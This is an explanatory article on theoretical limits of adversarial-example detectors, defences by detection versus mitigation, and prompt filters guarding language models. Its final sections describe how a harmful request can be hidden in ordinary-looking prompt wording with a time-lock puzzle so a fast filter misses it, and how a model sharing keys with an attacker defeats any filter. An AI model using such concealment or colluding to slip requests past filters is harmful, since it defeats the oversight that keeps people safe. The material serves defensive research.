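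Step 1 fails if the detector rejects the clean image, so false positives count as errors. Suppose a detector mislabels 50 of 1,000 clean images and rejects another 50. For 80 more, it accepts and mislabels some image within 8 brightness steps (8/255). The detector is robust on the remaining 820, so the new classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 82% against changes of 4/255. The classifier's accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies the detector's label for every image the detector accepts.

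Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because only three flips turn 000 into 111. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has an image within $\epsilon/2$ of it to which the classifier gives a different label. If the detector accepted an attacked image at distance $\epsilon$ with the wrong label, every image within $\epsilon/2$ of it would also have that wrong label, including the one halfway back to the clean image. The classifier would then be wrong on an image only $\epsilon/2$ from the clean one, which contradicts its robustness. This argument needs a halfway point, which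 always exists for the L2 and L-infinity norms but may not exist when distance is the number of pixels changed.

A detector built this way rejects many harmless images, because it rejects every clean image on which the classifier is accurate but not robust.

### Comparing detection claims with the best classifiers

Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so the theorem can be used to check new claims about detectors. If a detector's reported results imply a robust classifier far better than any known, either its developers have made a breakthrough in classification or the results are wrong.

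Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the error rate on clean images from 100%. On CIFAR-10, one detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 4.0, and had an error rate of 5% on clean images, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at a distortion of 2.0. The same detector's MNIST test allowed a distortion of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace the image with one of another digit.

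For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims for at least one test implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table shows the results for eight detectors from the earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Distortion limit $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
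| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifiers (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
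| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Most developers had tested only a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as worst-case estimates. The table therefore mainly shows that those attacks were too weak to establish robustness. Some developers never claimed that their detector would stop every attack.

Newer classifiers have not made the larger claims plausible. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, was 73.71% at 8/255, from a 2024 network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The best entry from 2021 has 66.56%. A classifier's robust accuracy cannot be higher at 10/255 than at 8/255, so the 81% that the Mahalanobis detector implies at 10/255 would still beat the record by at least seven points.

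A new detector that claims more than about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would likewise imply a classifier more robust than any on record. For ImageNet, a claim at 8/255 should be compared with classifiers at 4/255. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses that limit in its example of an ImageNet test. The closest case in Tramèr's table is Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, whose claim at 10/255 implies more than twice the robust accuracy of the best classifier in his comparison.

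A detector built from the record classifier by the reverse construction would reject at least 20% of harmless images, because the classifier labels 93.68% of clean images correctly but only 73.71% robustly. The detector would have a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 16/255, if the attacks behind the ranking found the worst cases.

Passing the check does not show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed because it implied a robust accuracy of 66% at 4/255, below the best classifier's 79%, yet later attacks reduced its detection rate to zero. The outcome also depends on which results are used. When Roth and colleagues tested the same detector against attackers who did not know about it, it had a false-positive rate of 0.2% and missed 0.9% of attacks. If the network mislabelled 5% of clean images, those figures would imply a robust accuracy of about 94% at 4/255, and the detector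 would fail the check.

Certified defences avoid this problem because their developers prove a minimum robust accuracy instead of estimating it with attacks. Tramèr found that the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a distortion limit of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When he doubled both limits, the figures were 33% and 32%. The theorem does not require such a close match, since a slow enough computation could certify more images, but the match suggests that with current methods a detector can handle about twice as much distortion as a classifier, and not much more.

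### What the theorem leaves open

The search in the second step may be infeasible. An image has thousands of pixel values, and finding an accepted image near $\hat x$ is a hard optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector when every equally robust classifier is slow.

Whether this matters for photographs depends on what limits robust classifiers today. Tramèr suspects the main limit is data. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and he knows of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone. As evidence, he cites a proof that robust classification needs more data for one artificial task, and he notes that adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. The heavy use of synthetic images in RobustBench's top entries fits this view. But the team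 behind the record network also trained a smaller one with 300 million synthetic images, and it reached only 71.59%, so computation seems to help somewhat too.

The constructed classifier would not qualify for RobustBench. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that run an optimisation loop for each input, use randomness or generally have zero gradients, because such defences often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. These rules also exclude randomised diffusion purification, so the RobustBench record is not an upper limit for every kind of defence.

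The proof also assumes that the distance between inputs obeys the triangle inequality, and that the original input's label stays correct throughout the surrounding ball. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey the triangle inequality. Prompts fit these assumptions even less well. One could count the tokens that an attacker adds or replaces, but a paraphrase can replace nearly every token without changing the request, while adding "not" can reverse it. There is no obvious limit within which every version of a prompt should get the same treatment.

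Finally, the theorem covers every adversarial example that exists, even if no attacker could find it in a reasonable time. A detector that made adversarial examples very hard to find would be useful in practice but would still not meet Tramèr's definition.

### Detecting an attack or answering it correctly

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) considers only attackers with limited computing power and sets no limit on distortion. In its setting, a defender trains a model and gives it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. A defence by detection must flag the batch if the model answers too much of it wrongly. A defence by mitigation may compute new answers, and must either get nearly all of them right or flag the batch. Both may flag natural inputs only rarely.

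For classification, they prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the model's own answers along with the flag. A mitigator becomes a detector by comparing its answers with the model's and flagging the batch if they differ too often. Suppose the model and the mitigator each make at most 20 errors on 1,000 natural inputs, so they disagree on at most 40. If an attacker makes the model wrong on more than 70 inputs while the mitigator is wrong on at most 30, the two must disagree on more than 40. Feature squeezing uses the same idea.

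This construction is fast, unlike Tramèr's, but its result is weaker because a mitigator may also reject inputs. The construction therefore does not turn a detector into a classifier that labels every input.

The comparison between detection and classification works because each input has only one correct label. A generative model can answer the same question correctly in many ways, so two correct answers may have nothing in common. For such models, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where mitigation is possible but detection is not.

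Each input in this task has a difficulty level. A correct answer to an input at level $k$ is any valid input at least $\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ levels higher, and a model needs about $k$ training samples to handle level $k$. Half of all natural inputs are encrypted. The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it as harder inputs until the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the input that caused the failure. The detector cannot distinguish this input from a natural encrypted one, even with far more samples than the defender used for training.

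A mitigator can answer correctly without recognising the attack. If the model was trained on 10,000 samples, the hardest input the attacker can get from it is at about level 10,100. The mitigator can handle that input by collecting a few hundred fresh samples that the attacker has not seen and training a slightly stronger model. In general, if the original model was trained on $K$ samples, the mitigator needs only on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ more, provided the attacker has far fewer than $K$.

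The proof assumes that the trainer is honest and that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. The theorem shows that detecting an attack can be harder than answering it correctly, the reverse of what many detector developers assumed. The task is artificial, so the theorem does not show that detection is impossible for chatbots.

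Mitigation is not always easy either. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to remove hidden backdoors from a model without detecting them. When the function to be learned has no structure, a defender who can only query the corrupted model does no better than one who trains a new model from random samples.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a fast filter cannot always protect a slower language model. For any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a model that an attacker can make produce harmful output, using prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones. Such a filter's detection rate would be almost equal to its false-positive rate.

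The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret primes. Without the primes, the only known method is to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and extra processors do not help. Whoever made the puzzle can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. For instance, let $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets $2^4=16$ at once. A real puzzle uses enormous primes and a much larger $t$.

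The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to a puzzle that the guarded model has time to solve but the filter does not, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an ordinary prompt. A language model picks each word using random bits. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, for example, a 0 might give "cat" and a 1 "dog". The attacker replaces the random bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the prompt looks like any other from that language model. The guarded model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter can recover the bits too, but without the puzzle's answer they look random.

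Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles is contrived. They reply that attacks that cryptographers once considered artificial later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Such precedents are a reason for caution, but they don't show that any deployed model behaves this way.

The theorem leaves several defences possible. A filter that runs as long as the model could solve the puzzle, though Ball and colleagues object that a filter this powerful could replace the model and would itself need to be trustworthy. The theorem also does not cover filters that use the model's internal computation. The probe in Anthropic's prompt filter, for example, takes very little compute but reads the guarded model's hidden states, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

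If the model cooperates with the attacker, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails. Ball and colleagues prove this for a model that shares a secret key with the attacker and for one that publishes a key for encrypting requests. The proofs need only standard cryptographic assumptions, which are weaker than assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. They apply to every polynomial-time filter, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

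Checking the model's answers helps if harm is easy to recognise. For example, an output filter can block a bomb recipe even if the request for it was hidden. Ball and colleagues therefore consider answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They construct a model and a standard of harm for which no polynomial-time filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This example is also artificial, because the standard of harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer.

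Ball and colleagues' last result concerns sanitisers that rewrite prompts. It relies on watermarks, hidden signals that developers put into generated text to show where it came from. If a watermark survives a certain kind of editing, an attacker can use the same technique to hide a harmful request that survives it too. A sanitiser that paraphrases every prompt would therefore fail if someone built a watermark that withstands the same paraphrasing. However, they note that fully provable watermarking has not yet been achieved.
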